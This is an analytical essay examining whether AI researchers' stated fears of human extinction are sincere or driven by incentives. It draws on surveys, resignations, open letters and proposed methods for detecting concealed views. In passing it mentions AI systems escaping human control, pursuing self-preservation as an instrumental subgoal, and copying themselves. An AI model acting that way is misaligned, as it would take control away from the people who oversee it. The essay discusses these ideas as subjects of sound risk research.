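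Amodei's earlier "tail risk" and his later 25% aren't directly comparable, because "really, really badly" can include disasters that leave most people alive. *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), a blogger's notes on a talk with him that same July, also records his view that the risk would be much higher if AGI came soon, perhaps by scaling up existing techniques. Over the next eight years, scaling did produce far more capable systems, so by his own earlier reasoning he had grounds to raise his estimate. And in October 2024, when he already had a product to sell, he published a 14,000-word essay about how much good AI could do, partly because people thought of him as a "doomer".

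The two records don't support the simple prediction that company heads talk up the risk of extinction once they have something to sell, but they also don't show what either man privately believed. Around the end of 2023, an employee of a leading AI company told a journalist that they had discussed the subject with "basically everyone relevant" in very private settings, and that the concern was usually genuine. This testimony is useful, but the source is unnamed and worked in the industry.

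### Coxon, Hubinger and the share sale

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he said he was leaving the industry.

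Coxon rejected the commercial argument. NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'* quotes him as writing that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". If anything, he wrote, many executives and senior researchers understated their concern, choosing words that would sound sensible in the press while expressing fear in private.

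The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly agreed with him. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote, and he put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to solve the problem. He thought the risk from present models was low, but feared superintelligence that arises when AI systems improve themselves.

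Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that many people saw Hubinger's post as either a terrible communications mistake or calculated fear marketing. Anthropic was weeks away from an IPO that could value the company at $2 trillion. Axios doesn't name anyone who made the marketing accusation or give any evidence that Anthropic planned the post.

The approaching sale gave Anthropic a reason to make its technology look powerful. But Hubinger also said the company didn't know how to make superintelligence safe, which could frighten investors and encourage politicians to restrict its work. Senator Bernie Sanders had already proposed a ban on superintelligence and was organising a briefing for other senators the following week. Coxon's resignation also determined when Hubinger replied. If the reply was marketing, Hubinger either took advantage of a colleague's departure or had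 arranged it with Coxon.

Hubinger's figure was similar to estimates others had given before the sale was close. Hinton had estimated a 10–20% chance of extinction, and Musk had gone as high as 20%. To test Hubinger's own sincerity, an investigator could look for estimates he gave before Anthropic had any prospect of selling shares.

Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher whom Leahy and Alfour had accused of silence, joined OpenAI's board that same Wednesday. He wrote that he expected people to permanently lose control of superintelligence if they built it without more robust alignment, and that most people could then die. His new position can't explain this view, because by 2023 he had already talked publicly about a high chance of doom.

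Coxon's financial position makes him harder to dismiss. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Anthropic employees who leave within six months keep none of their shares. Coxon left after four months, and told Mills that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Other researchers who resigned over safety had usually worked for years first, so they could presumably keep their shares.

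How much Coxon gave up isn't public, so nobody can compare it with what Kokotajlo risked at OpenAI. Coxon also still owns shares in OpenAI, so he could benefit if frightening talk made AI companies more valuable, though accusing OpenAI of irresponsibility would be an odd way to raise its share price. He may have gained something other than money, since his post received more than 110 million views and that much attention could start a career as a campaigner.

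Only some of his later remarks were alarming. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that he told CNN there was no risk of extinction from current models, and told the Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of the following year. He told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of competitors. Someone who only wanted to frighten people would have had little reason to mention that, or to say that current models posed no risk of extinction.

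Giving up the shares is evidence that Coxon meant what he said about himself, but much weaker evidence about "the people building AI", whose views he hadn't surveyed. In the same thread he wrote that many people at OpenAI had "not deeply internalised the civilisational stakes", which is hard to reconcile with a general claim that AI's builders fear extinction. Hubinger's "we" is also weak evidence about his colleagues in general, because he could know his own team's views well and still be wrong about the rest of the company. The two men also gave different deadlines, with Coxon referring to the end of the decade and Hubinger to the next ten years.

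Even so, the man who had just given up his stake in Anthropic and the one who still worked there said much the same thing a day apart. That makes it less likely that the share sale prompted the message. But both had worked among colleagues who talked this way, which could have influenced them even if money didn't.

### Taylor's argument about timelines

In 2019 Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, argued that incentives led people to predict timelines for AGI that were too short, and called the result a scam. She thought that people were mostly deceiving themselves rather than consciously lying, but that the effect on the public was much the same.

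Her first argument was about money. A project that promises results soon can justify a larger budget. The founder of the Human Brain Project predicted in 2009 that it would simulate a human brain within ten years, and the project later received more than a billion euros from the European Union. By 2013, many people already considered it a failure. Fear of a rival can also justify a larger budget. When Japan began its Fifth Generation computer project in 1982, American companies formed a consortium in response and the Defense Department started a large programme. Ten years later, when the Japanese project was falling short of its goals, some American computer scientists told The New York Times privately that colleagues had perhaps exaggerated the threat to get government money.

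Taylor heard something similar in conversations about AI risk, where people said that careful researchers had to build AGI before careless ones did. She also said that short timelines could escape criticism because some people claimed to have reasons to expect AGI soon that they couldn't reveal without helping someone build it. For the same reason, a respected person had discouraged her from writing about the technical arguments.

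She also cited the treatment of critics as evidence. After Hubert Dreyfus argued in 1965 that existing techniques couldn't produce general intelligence, his MIT colleagues in AI "dared not be seen having lunch" with him, he later recalled. Joseph Weizenbaum, who disagreed with him, made a point of eating with him in public. Taylor thought researchers were now treating Gary Marcus, a critic of deep learning, similarly by telling him to propose an alternative or make his case inside the field.

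One of the people she quoted, the AI professor Zachary Lipton, replied that she had left out that he was considerably more sceptical than Marcus of AGI arriving soon, so his irritation with Marcus was not an attempt to protect short timelines. Another commenter pointed out that researchers often accused Marcus of inventing opponents, because they thought hardly anyone seriously claimed that AGI was near.

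Several other commenters thought someone could make an equally good case that incentives biased researchers towards long timelines. Researchers who remembered the AI winters associated short timelines with hype and feared for the field's credibility. Someone who said that AGI was far away but that today's AI would transform industry could attract funding without having to deal with the dangers. Secrecy could also favour long timelines in public debate, because people who thought they knew how to build AGI would keep quiet while sceptics explained their reasoning freely. But one reply strengthened Taylor's case by extending it to nonprofits and universities, which sell advice and become more valuable when a technology seems both promising and dangerous.

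Taylor answered that she couldn't have written an equally compelling essay about long timelines. Six years later, one reader wrote that they had been far too pessimistic about AI's commercial prospects, and that the "boosters", whatever their motives, had been right in 2019 to say that people underrated it. That the boosters were right makes it harder to argue that incentives had pushed their forecasts too high, though it doesn't show that they were sincere.

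### Pressure or self-selection

Taylor wrote about AGI timelines. A broader version of her argument is that safety researchers also inflate their P(doom). The two are related because an earlier arrival leaves less time to prepare. AE Studio found that alignment researchers thought their colleagues expected AGI sooner than those colleagues actually did. This gives the argument some support, because researchers who adjusted their answers to fit that mistaken impression would give shorter timelines than they believed.

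The same could happen with P(doom). A researcher who privately thinks the risk is 10% but believes that colleagues average 30% might say 20% to fit in. But most of the people who tried to guess the results of Bensinger's survey guessed too low. If safety researchers made the same mistake about their peers, trying to fit in would lower the estimates they state.

People may join the safety community because they are already worried, which would explain its high risk estimates more simply than incentives do. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 AI researchers put the chance of catastrophe above 20%, and half of them move into safety research, along with 5% of the other 900. That makes 95 safety researchers, of whom 50, or 53%, put the chance above 20%, compared with 10% of the original 1,000, even though nobody has changed their mind or exaggerated.

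To separate self-selection from social pressure, an investigator would have to ask people for their estimates before they join the community and again a year or two later. Self-selection would make the estimates high from the start, while social pressure would make them rise towards what newcomers think their colleagues believe. Prentice and Miller saw this kind of shift in male students, whose attitudes moved towards a drinking norm that they had misjudged. Estimates might also rise because newcomers learn new arguments or AI improves, so the investigator would also need to follow similar people who stayed outside the community.

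Telling some members the true average could also help. If those who had overestimated their colleagues' worry then lowered their own stated numbers, the mistaken impression had probably been raising those numbers. They might have been trying to fit in or sincerely deferring to others, and comparing named with anonymous answers would help show which. The effect of funding is harder to isolate, but an investigator could follow people who narrowly won or missed a safety grant. The two groups should start with similar views, so a later gap would suggest that the grant, or the work it paid for, had influenced them.

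### A majority that keeps quiet

LeCun claimed in the autumn of 2023 that very few of his academic colleagues believed in doomsday scenarios, and that Hinton, Bengio and a few others were vocal exceptions. If most researchers are unworried and rarely say so, the public could overestimate how worried researchers are, even if everyone who speaks is sincere.

Researchers who think extinction is far-fetched may have little reason to say so, and probably have other things to write about. Their lack of worry also gives them no reason to resign from a company. Coxon's announcement was reported around the world, but the thousands of people who went to work as usual that day received no coverage. Some may also fear a hostile reaction, as Dreyfus's colleagues did, although Dreyfus doubted that AI would succeed, not that it was dangerous.

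The 2022 survey of language-processing researchers partly supports LeCun, since most of those who took a side rejected the statement about an AI catastrophe. But those who agreed with it were far more than a few exceptions. The researchers also predicted the size of this minority well, so loud pessimists hadn't misled them about it.

People outside the field could still have been misled. If 36% of researchers are worried, they would make up two-thirds of the voices heard if they were about three and a half times as likely to be heard as the others. News coverage could easily produce that ratio, though unworried figures such as LeCun, Ng and Huang are prominent too. Surveys that reach researchers who never speak publicly, such as one from University College London, show what most researchers think better than counts of interviews and resignations do.

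### What an incentive can show

A listener who knows that a researcher gains by sounding worried should give that researcher's stated concern less weight, but should not treat it as evidence that the researcher is calm. Suppose half of a company's 100 researchers are privately worried and all 50 say so. The company rewards alarm, so 20 of the others claim to be worried too. Of the 70 who say they are worried, 50, or 71%, mean it. A listener who started out thinking there was a 50% chance that any given researcher was worried should therefore raise that estimate when the researcher claims to be. If all 100 said they were worried, the listener would learn nothing from their statements and should keep the estimate at 50%.

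The calculation is the same for understatement. If a company punishes alarm and 20 of the 50 worried researchers claim to be calm, 71% of those who say they are calm mean it. So the risk of losing a job for voicing worry doesn't show that employees who say they are calm are hiding it.

It is also often unclear which incentive is stronger. An employee of an AI company who warns of extinction might make its technology look valuable or bring on a ban, and might impress close colleagues while angering the chief executive. Critics can therefore call a warning insincere because the employee owns shares, or call silence insincere because the employee fears the chief executive. Ng observed that large companies would benefit from fear of AI and concluded that they were creating it. Someone who finds that too quick should be equally slow to conclude from Huang's interest in selling chips that he is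 secretly afraid.

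## Whether the gap can be explained without concealment

In a mid-2022 survey, 48% of researchers who had recently published at either of two leading machine learning conferences gave at least a 10% chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be extremely bad, with human extinction as the example. In 2023 Rob Bensinger, who had run the 2021 survey of safety researchers, said he saw far less alarm on social media and in mainstream outlets than he would expect from a field where half the members thought their work had a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

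Researchers may admit on a private form what they won't say in public, but Bensinger mostly had other explanations for the gap in mind. He thought few researchers had firm reasons to expect a good outcome. In his view, most either hadn't thought about it much or saw reasons both to worry and not to, and they assumed things would go well unless overwhelming evidence showed otherwise.

He suggested that researchers confused cautious predictions with cautious decisions, and borrowed an example from Yudkowsky. To be conservative, someone forecasting a toll bridge's revenue might assume half the expected traffic, while the engineer might assume ten times as much. He also thought researchers were waiting for an unmistakable warning, expected AGI to resemble the systems they already knew, and found extinction too abstract to take seriously. Only part of this involves concealment. People who are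 quietly worried may look calm while they wait for someone else to speak first, as in Granovetter's threshold model.

The survey produced a number, but Bensinger judged the field's public tone by impression, without counting alarmed and calm statements. The tone has also changed since. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said in a video interview that the chance of extinction is at least 10%, and called that number absurdly high. The puzzle therefore fits the field of 2022 and 2023 better than today's.

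### What AI Impacts asked

The 48% comes from a series of surveys by AI Impacts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest, which 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues answered in the autumn of 2023. Nearly all of them gave a probability that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), if it came to exist, would have an extremely bad effect. They also answered one of three randomly assigned questions about extinction.

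| What respondents put a probability on | Answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| The long-run effect of HLMI is extremely bad, such as human extinction | 2,704 | 9% | 5% |

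Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a comparably bad outcome. The 38% is for the HLMI question, which had produced Bensinger's 48% a year earlier. Katja Grace, who has led all the surveys, concedes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that nobody knows how much of the probability is for literal extinction. Some respondents wrote in other disasters, and "disempowerment" could include a future in which people survive but machines hold power permanently.

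Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, gives the results of the fourth survey, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. On the general extinction question, about future AI advances, the mean answer was 18.3% and the median 10%. Across all three extinction questions, 51% of 1,489 respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* cites a survey from the same month, apparently this one, in which a quarter of researchers gave 1% or less, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

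The median on the general question doubled in a year, but opinion may have moved much less. If most people answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%, the median jumps from one to the other as soon as the share giving at least 10% passes half. On the extinction questions, that share was already between 41% and 51% in 2023. The mean rose by only two points. AI Impacts thinks the survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues it draws on.

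### One worry or one probability

In a University College London survey, few researchers seem to worry about extinction at all, which would explain the gap without concealment. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) surveyed more than 4,000 researchers who had published AI papers, in June and July 2024. One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and the team sorted the 3,718 written answers by hand. Only 3.4% named existential risk, compared with 10.6% for malicious use, 8.8% for misinformation and 7.1% for jobs. The team presents this as a corrective to the attention that AI safety gives to long-term, speculative risks.

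But a person's greatest worry doesn't show how likely they think other risks are. Suppose every researcher put the chance of extinction at 5% and was nearly certain that AI would flood the internet with misinformation. They might all name misinformation as their greatest worry, even though their median probability of extinction would still be 5%.

AI Impacts' respondents ranked their concerns in a similar order. In its fourth survey, according to Portfolio, 83% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly chosen goals. The median respondent in the same survey put the probability of extinction or disempowerment at 10%.

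Another group of experts gave high probabilities but did not agree on a main worry. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks to have more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. A "catastrophe" could be much less severe than extinction, and included financial losses of more than $100 billion. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that when each expert named three top concerns, no risk appeared on more than 27% of the lists.

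The 3.4% also depends on how the London team sorted the answers. The team counted "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately, though AI Impacts' extinction questions could cover all three categories. One answer could go into up to three categories, so the combined share is between 4.0% and 8.4%, which is still small.

The two surveys are therefore compatible, and the London result helps to explain why researchers sound calm in public. They probably talk about what worries them most, and for more than nine in ten that is something other than extinction. Respondents writing their own answer can also avoid an awkward subject by naming another worry, which is harder when the question asks for the probability of extinction. Stigma could therefore have lowered the 3.4% more than the median of 5%, but neither survey tested this.

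### Hopeful on balance

Someone can see a substantial risk of catastrophe from AI and still be optimistic about it. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 68% of respondents thought high-level machine intelligence was more likely to have a good effect than a bad one, but almost half of them also gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad effect. In the London survey, 87% thought the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced the risks.

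Researchers like these could sound calm in public without hiding anything, especially when arguing with someone more worried. A researcher who puts the risk at 5% will disagree with someone who says AI will almost certainly kill everyone, and may sound dismissive. The same researcher would sound alarmed when arguing with someone who put the risk at zero. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 55% of respondents who answered a question about other people's concerns over AI's future risks said these were due "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research. Many probably thought the warnings they heard were exaggerated, even if they didn't consider the risk negligible.

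People can also take the danger seriously without thinking the field should change what it does now. More than half of respondents called the alignment problem very important or among the most important problems in AI, but they generally didn't think working on it today was more valuable than working on other problems. Asked what speed of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose slower than at present, 27% the current speed and 38% faster.

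Support among AI researchers for slowing AI development may have grown. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. In AI Impacts' fourth survey, only 34% wanted slower progress. Researchers may have changed their minds, but the difference could also come from the questions or the sample.

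### Not knowing the arguments

Researchers may also be calm because they have never studied the case for alarm. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts, including graduate students, for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* Of these, 77% (78% in the paper's summary) agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. A third had at most heard of the alignment problem.

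The 77% may not reflect widespread alarm, because 43% of the sample also agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20% agreed with both. Someone who holds both views might say at a conference that the danger is exaggerated and still want somebody to work on it.

Field thinks that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. Respondents who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to say that people overstate the risks. But the correlation was only −0.23, so differences in familiarity can account for about 5% of the variation in that answer. Safety researchers made up 9% of the sample and were better informed and much more worried than the rest, so they may have produced part of the correlation. Worry could also lead people to read about the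 subject.

The survey included a small experiment relevant to this question. Each respondent read one of four passages, assigned at random. Three warned about AI or other technologies, and the fourth was a news article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Respondents' views moved slightly towards concern, but too little to show that any of the passages had an effect. Reading a short excerpt doesn't make someone familiar with a body of research, so unfamiliarity could still matter. But the experiment gives little reason to think that most sceptics would become alarmed if they heard the arguments.

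Unfamiliarity better explains why researchers don't act on the probabilities they give. Someone who has heard that AI might escape human control may give it a 5% probability without having a clear idea of how it would happen or what they could do about it.

### Numbers given on request

The survey numbers may not describe beliefs at all. A commenter replied to Bensinger that most machine learning researchers have no stable opinion about how likely extinction is. In the commenter's view, they distrust abstract arguments that lack direct evidence and tend to leave extinction out of the outcomes they consider, but will still give a number when surveyed. If that is right, they have no belief about the probability of extinction to conceal.

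The AI Impacts results give this view some support. Losing control of AI is only one way in which AI advances could cause extinction or disempowerment, so the risk from it can't be higher than the risk from all the ways combined. Yet respondents asked about loss of control gave a mean probability of 19.4%, while those asked the broader question gave a mean of 16.2%. With samples this large, chance alone would rarely produce such a difference.

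The question about HLMI had the lowest mean of the four, at 9%. If anything, it should have had the highest, because it covered all extremely bad outcomes and respondents had to assume that HLMI would exist. Respondents had to divide 100% among effects ranging from extremely good to extremely bad, which may have reminded them that other outcomes were possible.

An experiment that Grace and colleagues cite found a far larger effect among college graduates. Some saw examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the existential risk from AI were almost a million times lower than those of people asked in another way.

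Grace doubts that AI researchers write 5% when they mean something tiny. Someone whose real estimate was one in a million would more naturally write 0% or 1%. Also, those who had thought most about the social effects of superhuman machines gave numbers similar to or somewhat higher than other researchers' numbers. They should have given the lowest numbers if further thought made people realise that the risk was minuscule.

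Her reply makes it unlikely that most respondents thought the risk was negligible. But answers vary too much between questions to treat a researcher's 5% or 15% as a settled belief. An investigator could learn more by asking the same people again a few months later and recording what they had done in between. If their answers changed at random and had no connection with the research they chose or the letters they signed, Bensinger's puzzle would mostly disappear.

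### Who answered

The surveys might also exaggerate how worried the field is. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, says he declined to take the 2023 survey after reading it because many questions took the perspective of an "AI-doomer". He objected that some required respondents to assume high-level machine intelligence would be built. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the questions invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face, an AI company, ignored the invitation, as she usually does with requests for work from strangers. She suspects that such surveys attract junior researchers and people who want to be heard.

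Only 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part, so nonresponse bias could be large. Suppose 40% of respondents, but only 20% of nonrespondents, would put the risk at 10% or more. The figure for everyone contacted would then be 23%. The gap between private opinion and public tone would be smaller, leaving less for concealment to explain.

Grace replies that the invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% finished the survey. She accepts that AI safety researchers are probably more likely to take part, but only 10% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of superhuman machines. Among those who had thought little or very little about the subject, the median answer was still 5%.

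That is a good answer to the claim that people already deeply worried about AI produced the result. It also supports the commenter who thought the estimates reflected little thought, because some of these people said they couldn't remember ever thinking about the subject before they estimated a probability.

The people most like Dietterich are those who opened the survey and left. According to Grace, about 15% of those who looked at the questions answered none of them. If all of these people would have given less than 5% on the HLMI question, the share giving at least 5% would fall from 58% to 49%, and the median would drop to just below 5%. This assumption is extreme, since some of them presumably ran out of time or lost interest. Grace also points out that only the third page they could see mentioned extinction, and that many had probably left before reaching it.

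Dietterich's objection to assuming that HLMI will exist doesn't explain the headline numbers either. The question with that assumption had the lowest mean, and the three questions about extinction didn't include it.

The London team criticises AI Impacts for treating researchers as if they could predict the future, and notes that the organisation focuses on existential risk. AI Impacts has also received money from funders connected with effective altruism. But the London survey is at least as vulnerable to non-response bias. Its stated response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the questionnaire, but the team analysed only 4,260 responses from 99,516 invitations, or about 4%. People who dislike speculation about extinction may have avoided the AI Impacts survey, and people who worry about extinction had no particular reason to answer the London one.

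### Tests that could detect concealment

Some researchers could be hiding their worry even if all these explanations are true, so a calm public tone isn't enough to tell. An investigator could test this more directly by randomly telling half of a group of researchers that their answers will appear under their names, and the other half that nobody will identify them. If the named half gave lower probabilities of harm from AI, researchers would be understating their concern in public, while higher ones would mean they were overstating it. The investigator would also have to count refusals in each half, since the most worried researchers might drop out rather than give a false number.

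A list experiment can test whether people hold back even on a private form. Two groups report only how many statements on a list they agree with, and one group's list includes an extra, sensitive statement, such as "There is at least a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction." The difference between the groups' average counts estimates the share of people who agree with that statement. If a smaller share agrees when asked directly, people were hiding the view when they answered the direct question.

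The method needs a very large sample, because the harmless statements add noise. With 300 people in each group and a standard deviation of 1 in the counts, the standard error of the difference is

√(1/300 + 1/300) ≈ 0.08.

The margin of error is about twice that, or 16 percentage points either way. Suppose 36% agreed with the sensitive statement when asked directly, and the list experiment gave an estimate of 50%. That would suggest that more than a quarter of the people who held the view had hidden it, but the 14-point difference could easily be due to chance. Dividing all 2,778 respondents of the 2023 survey into two groups would reduce the margin to about 7 points. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 3,000 people in each group.

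Drazen Prelec, a psychologist at MIT, proposed a different method in 2004, called the Bayesian truth serum. Respondents answer a question and predict how everyone else will answer it. Each answer then earns a score of

ln(actual share / predicted share),

where the predicted share is, strictly, the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. A separate score rewards accurate predictions. An answer gains points if it turns out to be more common than the group predicted.

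This scoring method rewards honesty if people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Suppose worried researchers believe that 50% of the field is worried, unworried ones believe that 30% is, and each side knows what the other believes. A worried researcher expects half the field to guess 50% and half to guess 30%, for an average of 40%. "Worried" should then score ln(50/40), or +0.22, and "unworried" ln(50/60), or −0.18, so the honest answer scores higher. An unworried researcher expects an average guess of 36%, so "unworried" should score ln(70/64), or +0.09, and "worried" ln(30/36), or −0.18.

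The 2022 survey of language-processing researchers collected both answers and predictions, so its ordinary averages can be used to calculate approximate scores. The statement that AI could plausibly bring revolutionary change to society scores ln(73/57), or about +0.25. The statement that a catastrophe is plausible scores ln(36/37), or about −0.03.

The first score means that belief in revolutionary change was more common than respondents expected. That could be because researchers hid the belief or because they lacked occasions to discuss it. The statement that the field should make more use of other sciences scores +0.44, though researchers presumably weren't afraid to say so. A score near zero doesn't rule out concealment either, since respondents could accurately predict views that their colleagues hide.

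The approximation can also change the score substantially, because a geometric mean is never higher than an ordinary average and is much lower when guesses vary widely. If half of respondents had guessed 10%, 15% had guessed 50% and the rest 70%, the ordinary average for the catastrophe statement would still be 37%, but the geometric mean would be 25% and the score would be +0.36. If all the guesses had been 30% or 50%, with the same average, the strict score would be close to zero.

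These scores also couldn't have made anyone more honest, because the 2022 respondents weren't competing for them. To use the method as a test, an investigator would promise a random half of respondents a larger payment or charity donation for a higher score, and explain that honest answers usually earn more. If more people in that half called a catastrophe plausible, some in the other half were probably understating their concern.

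A search found no list experiments, truth-serum studies or randomised comparisons of named and private answers on AI researchers' views of AI risk. AI Impacts already assigns different questions to its respondents at random, so it could include such a test in its next survey.

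## What happens when researchers speak openly

If many researchers hide their worry because their colleagues seem calm, a few frank people or one alarming event could quickly change how worried the whole field sounds. AI researchers did sound more worried after public statements in 2023 and 2026, but by then they also had new reasons to worry.

### Smoke, fire alarms and embarrassment

The best-known argument that people wait for permission to worry is Yudkowsky's *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017). It starts from an experiment, published in 1968 by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. By his account, students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who feigned indifference did so only 10% of the time. Of eight groups of three ordinary students,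 five did nothing, even when the smoke was thick enough to make them cough.

If the presence of others made no difference, at least one student should have responded in 98% of the groups of three (1 − 0.25³). Someone responded in only three of the eight groups. Eight groups is a small sample, but chance would almost never produce a shortfall that large.

Yudkowsky's explanation is pluralistic ignorance. Each student is uneasy but doesn't want to look panicky, so they act calm while glancing at the others, who are doing the same. A fire alarm solves this by creating common knowledge, since everyone hears it and knows that the others hear it too, so nobody loses face by leaving. Yudkowsky points out that an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke from under a door, yet people have less trouble reacting to it. He concludes that people who ignore smoke are mainly afraid of looking foolish.

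Yudkowsky thought AGI would have no fire alarm, meaning no event that would tell everyone it was near. People who said it was too early to work on AI safety were in effect waiting for such an event, but they had never agreed on what it would be. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* lists several candidates, including winning at chess and Go, and notes that AI has since achieved them without convincing most people. One of Yudkowsky's readers had privately treated a win at Go as a sign, and became far more worried when it happened. If each person has a private sign like this, people will become worried at different times, and none of them will learn that it is now acceptable to say they are worried.

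But the students in the experiment may have sincerely concluded that the smoke was harmless because they saw two people ignoring it, rather than hiding their fear. An investigator would have to ask them privately what they had thought the smoke was to find out. The comparison with alarms isn't decisive either. Another reader pointed out that adults have practised reacting to fire alarms since childhood, so they may leave the building out of habit.

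Grace (2021) took Yudkowsky to mean that no development in AI would make alarm about AGI socially acceptable rather than embarrassing. In *Beyond fire alarms* she questioned his reading of the experiment and his assumption that only a single, unmistakable signal would work. An alarm may work by giving frightened people an excuse to leave without admitting fear, or by giving them an authority to follow. Weaker signals can have some of the same effects. If a respected scientist says AI is dangerous, or a survey finds that researchers put the chance of extinction at 5%, others have some excuse for saying that they are worried too. Grace also argued that people had been very cautious about nuclear weapons, the ozone hole and climate change, although no single moment made it acceptable to worry about any of them.

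### Hinton and the extinction statement

Hinton, then 75, announced in early May 2023 that he was leaving his job at Google. At the end of that month, he and Bengio signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it too. TIME also lists Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, and James Manyika, a vice president at Google, among the signatories.

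In March, an open letter had called for a six-month pause in AI development. Musk signed it, but the most powerful people at the AI companies did not, and critics called the pause implausible. The one-sentence May statement didn't propose any particular action, so a chief executive could sign it and go on building AI. Heads of companies probably risked little by signing, since they had no boss who might object. Junior researchers had more to fear, but much less once the head of their company had signed.

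A cascade would explain why so many prominent people spoke within a month of Hinton, but the timing would have been similar if each signatory had reacted separately to the new AI systems. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had both come out in the previous six months, and Hinton had only recently changed his mind. He also wasn't the first to speak, since Bengio had already signed the March letter.

The statement made it easier to say that AI could cause extinction, but apparently not to criticise an employer. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024) made such criticism a year later, and six of its thirteen signatories withheld their names, including everyone who still worked at OpenAI. Others went on to propose specific measures. In a joint statement described by Portside, scientists from the United States, China, Britain and elsewhere called for governments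 to agree on red lines, such as an AI system copying itself. Hinton and Bengio took part, as did researchers from leading Chinese institutions, some of which advise their government.

### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that AI might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" that progress, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

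The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, several of its co-founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list that day, when it had 1,134 entries. It included 533 employees of Anthropic, 330 of OpenAI, 191 of Google and 62 of Meta.

Signing carried less risk than criticising an employer had in 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the statement after it went live, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*. Meta declined to comment, Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. Even so, 267 of the first-day signatories, almost a quarter, were anonymous. Some may have feared their employer, and others may have wanted to avoid abuse from strangers or just preferred privacy.

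At Anthropic, social pressure could also have favoured signing, since the chief executive had signed the statement. But most of the staff did not sign. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi quotes a rough count of signatures as a share of each company's employees on LinkedIn: 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google DeepMind. These figures include staff who aren't researchers, and nobody knows how many of those who didn't sign heard about the statement in time, or how many disagreed with it.

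The count was 1,224 the next day, 1,293 the day after that, and 1,324 by 2 August, the figure Willison quotes. So about 86% of these people had signed by the end of the first day, and the additions then became smaller. In a cascade, the number should grow faster for a while before levelling off, and any growth like that must have happened while the statement was circulating privately. Once everyone could see over a thousand names, including some of the most senior people in the industry, fewer than 200 more people signed in five days. If fear of standing alone had stopped most of their colleagues from signing, more of them should have signed at that point.

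### What a signature says

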